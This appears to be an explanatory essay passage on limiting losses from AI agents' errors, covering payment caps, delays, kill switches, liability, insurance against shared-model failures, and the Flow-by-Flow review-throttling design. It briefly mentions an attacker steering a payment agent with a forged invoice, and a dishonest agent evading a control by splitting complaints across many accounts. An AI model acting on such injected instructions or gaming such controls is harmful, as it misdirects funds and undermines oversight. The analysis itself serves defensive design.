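| None, but someone notices | €125,000 | 30 minutes | 0 |
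| €50,000 in total | €50,000 | 12 minutes | 40 |
| €20,000 in total | €20,000 | 4.8 minutes | 100 |
| €5,000 in total | €5,000 | 72 seconds | 400 |
| €1,000 a day to any one account | €1,000 | 14 seconds | 0, if no supplier gets more than €1,000 |

The smallest total cap isn't necessarily the safest, because 400 requests a day would probably wear out the person approving them, and the cap limits the loss only if that person refuses to continue. If the approver caught the error only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, and nobody else noticed it, the average loss would be about €147,000. That is more than the loss with no cap if someone noticed the error after half an hour.

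A screen that summarized payments by recipient could let the approver spot the error in seconds. It would show 100 suppliers on a normal day and a single account after the error, while a list of 100 payments looks much the same whether or not the account number is right.

The limit per account is tighter and cheaper in this example, but only because the error sends all the money to one account. If the agent instead paid each of 100 suppliers twice, each would get only €400, which is too little to reach that limit. The total cap would still stop the agent after €20,000, but the approver would have to recognise the duplicates. The trading rules' requirement to reject apparent duplicates would therefore be useful for payments too.

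Neither cap helps much with scattered errors. If one payment in 100 goes to a wrong account, a different one each time, each batch contains a single bad payment of €200. The approver will probably miss it, and by the end of the day €20,000 has gone to wrong accounts without any limit working as intended. A later audit or complaints from unpaid suppliers would be more likely to reveal the errors.

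A cap's effect also depends on how the system adds up payments. If a company runs ten agents and gives each its own €20,000 cap, it can lose €200,000. The US trading rule avoids this by applying thresholds to each customer's total and to the broker's total. The EU standard requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. If the payment system updated its total only once an hour, 1,250 payments could go out before the cap took effect.

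### Stopping, delaying and reversing

A kill switch only prevents further actions. Under the EU trading standard, it cancels unexecuted orders but does not reverse completed trades. Stopping can also cause harm. A trading firm may have bought shares but not yet made the trade that offsets the risk, and a payment agent may leave wages unpaid. The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut down their algorithms without disrupting the market, and to have a plan for the remaining orders and positions.

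Exchanges can stop trading for everyone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to set policies on managing volatility, suspending a member's access and cancelling orders and transactions. US exchanges generally pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but a firm's error may ruin it without moving the index anywhere near 7%.

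Markets can reverse some errors by cancelling completed trades. This can harm the other party, who may already have relied on the trade, for instance by selling the shares to someone else. Clear deadlines for cancelling reduce that problem.

Payments that settle faster are harder to reverse. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires banks to deliver instant euro payments within ten seconds. Once the money has arrived, getting it back usually depends on the recipient, who may already have spent it or passed it on.

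However, a company that uses instant payments can still wait before sending them. If it holds the agent's payments for 30 minutes before sending them to its bank, an error that someone notices within that time costs nothing. In the example, all 625 payments would still be in the queue, where a kill switch could cancel them. Most suppliers wouldn't mind getting paid half an hour later. The delay requires no approvals, so it could be a better control than the cap for ordinary invoices, though not for a customer waiting at a till. It still depends on someone noticing the error in time, so a company would do well to use both the delay and the cap.

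### Who pays for the rest

If a firm's own agent loses the firm's money, the firm normally bears the loss. If a customer's agent makes a wrong payment, the bank's duty depends on what went wrong. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank generally has to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. If the customer supplied the wrong account number, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

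A wrong payment by an agent can resemble either case, because the customer authorised the agent to pay bills but not to pay a stranger. Much may depend on how the customer gave permission. If the permission covered payments of up to €200 to 50 named suppliers, a payment to anyone else was plainly outside it. If the customer told the agent to "handle the bills" and gave it full access to the account, the bank has a stronger argument that the payment was authorised. Whether the customer authorised the payment is even harder to decide if an attacker tricked the agent with a forged invoice.

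Trading rules offer one way to limit errors. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. The European Commission makes the broker responsible for that trading and requires every such order to pass through controls that the broker sets, with limits that only the broker can change. Before accepting a client, the broker must check the client's own controls, whether the client can meet its obligations, and who in the client's organisation deals with errors.

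A bank could likewise set its own cap on payments by customers' agents, which the agents could not raise. This would protect customers whose agents had poor controls or none. This arrangement suits companies better than households, because a broker can inspect a professional client's systems, but a bank can hardly inspect the agents that millions of people choose for themselves.

When an error costs customers more than it costs the firm, supervisory fines can give the firm a reason to prevent it. If better checks cost €200,000 and the supervisor discovers one such failure in ten, a fine has to exceed €2 million before the checks save the firm money. Refunds and damage to the firm's reputation would lower the fine needed. Knight's fine was less than 3% of its trading loss, so it can't have added much to the firm's reasons to avoid that error.

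Capital is the amount a firm can lose before it can no longer pay what it owes. Banks must hold some capital against operational losses, which include losses from failed systems. The EU trading standard also requires firms to base their risk limits partly on their capital. A company with €1 million in capital and 50 agents, each with a separate €20,000 cap, could lose all its capital if every agent failed at once, even though each cap looks cautious on its own.

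Insurance spreads a loss over many firms, but an insurer needs some idea of how often errors happen, which case reports can't provide. The insurer may insist on caps because the largest possible loss is easier to establish. Insurance also covers only money, so it can pay back a supplier but can't make a customer's data confidential again once an agent has published them.

### When many firms make the same mistake

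An insurer needs larger reserves if its customers use the same model and its errors hit them all at once. Suppose that 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a €5 million error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects one claim a year, and €25 million is enough to pay all claims in more than 99.9% of years. If the errors all happen together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €500 million in the other. The average yearly cost is €5 million in both cases, but the insurer needs 20 times as much money in reserve in the second.

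The FSB (2026) lists concentration among the risks of relying on outside AI suppliers, and notes that smaller institutions in some countries work with AI providers on credit scoring. A faulty update from a shared supplier could reach all its customers on the same day, though the resulting errors would not all be identical, because each firm uses its own instructions, data and limits. If 1,000 firms each capped their losses at €20,000, the total could still reach €20 million, and each firm can limit only its own loss.

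If five banks each wrongly refuse a credit applicant with a probability of 10%, and their errors are independent, all five refuse the applicant in one case out of 100,000. If they all use the same model in the same way, all five refuse in one case out of ten. Going to another bank then doesn't help, and the applicant can only appeal, which works only if the reviewer doesn't rely on the same score.

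A wrongful loan refusal also has no natural loss limit, because it moves no money and so doesn't count toward a spending cap. The bank loses at most its profit on the loan, while the applicant may lose a home or a business. Even many wrongful refusals together can look like prudent lending.

A bank could adapt the trading rule on repeated executions by pausing a credit model after every 200 refusals until someone has reviewed a random 20 of them. If 10% of refusals were wrong and the reviewer recognised 70% of those, each review would have a 77% chance of catching at least one. The bank could hold the refusal letters until the review is finished, because a refusal is easy to reverse before it is sent, unlike a payment to the wrong account.

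### Counting instead of judging

A payment cap stops the agent without requiring anyone to judge whether a payment is right. Naito's proposed design, Flow-by-Flow, applies a similar principle to written material that people must review. It is meant for places such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit documents, errors can do serious harm, no program can check correctness, and a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes.

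The design first estimates how much work a submission will cause, using only features that a program can count:

$$S=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\max(1,x_i)^{w_i}$$

For a patent application, x₁ might be the number of claims divided by the usual number in the field, x₂ the length divided by the usual length, and so on. The weights wᵢ come from records of how long reviews took. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 8, and an ordinary one scores 1. Features below the usual level don't reduce the score, so an applicant can't offset ten times the usual number of claims by writing a short text.

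Next, the institution caps its reviewers' hours below the level at which their error rates start to rise. Unfinished work waits for the next period. If submitters exceed their allowance or the score limit, a verified person must spend extra time of their own on each submission. They cannot pay money instead, and the same time cannot count toward several submissions. This requirement must not depend on anyone judging the content or take up reviewers' time.

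To show that all this is possible, Naito gives a deliberately crude example in which the submitter waits in an office that checks identity documents. If the base time is two hours, an application with a score multiplier of 8 requires a 16-hour wait. A person can generate 100,000 applications almost for free, but would have to arrange 100,000 waits. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because it burdens people who are disabled or poor, or who live far away.

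Nobody has tried the design, so the only test in the paper is a simulation with assumed growth rates. In the median case, the workload exceeds capacity in year 5 with better supervision alone and in year 8 with the full design. The result depends heavily on how long the score works before submitters learn to get around it in their writing. If its effect fades within about six years, the design does better in fewer than half of the simulations. In a pessimistic case, the design does worse more often than better, because running it takes resources away from supervision. By year 20, more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity with or without the design.

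Customer complaints to a bank offer another test of the idea, since anyone can send one and an agent can write thousands. A bank's own payment agents fall outside the idea's scope, because the bank decides how many payments they make. A complaints team that has 100 hours a week and needs 15 minutes for each complaint can handle 400. If 1,000 arrive each week, the cap ensures that the team still spends 15 minutes on each complaint it reaches, but the backlog grows by 600 a week. After ten weeks, a new complaint waits about 15 weeks. The reviewers stay effective, but customers who are owed money wait longer for it. Naito acknowledges that the cap cannot prevent such a backlog unless the institution also limits what it admits.

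The score is a good way to protect reviewers' time, but it is also a poor way to choose which cases deserve that time. A payment cap directly measures the money at risk, whereas the number of pages in a complaint indicates how long it takes to read, but not whether it is true or how much harm a wrong decision would do. A dishonest agent could avoid the extra wait by sending short, simple complaints from many verified customers, while an honest small business with 40 disputed charges and a thick file would face it.

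### Medicine and public services

Preventive limits transfer fairly well to medicine. A hospital can cap single doses and the total dose over a day, just as financial firms cap single orders and total exposure, and it can require a second person to authorise exceptions. Stopping a treatment can be as dangerous as continuing it, though, so a kill switch needs a safe alternative, such as a nurse who takes over. Refunds and insurance transfer least well, because money can compensate an injured patient but can't undo the injury. Naito leaves diagnosis by a fixed medical staff outside the Flow-by-Flow design, because the hospital controls its caseload and better supervision may keep pace with that caseload.

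A public agency can cap and delay benefit payments much as a company does with invoices. Wrongly stopping someone's benefit resembles wrongly refusing credit, because the error appears in the agency's accounts as a saving. The agency can pay the arrears later, but the recipient may have lost their home by then. A sensible rule would let a system approve or continue payments within a cap, but require a human to confirm any decision to stop payments.
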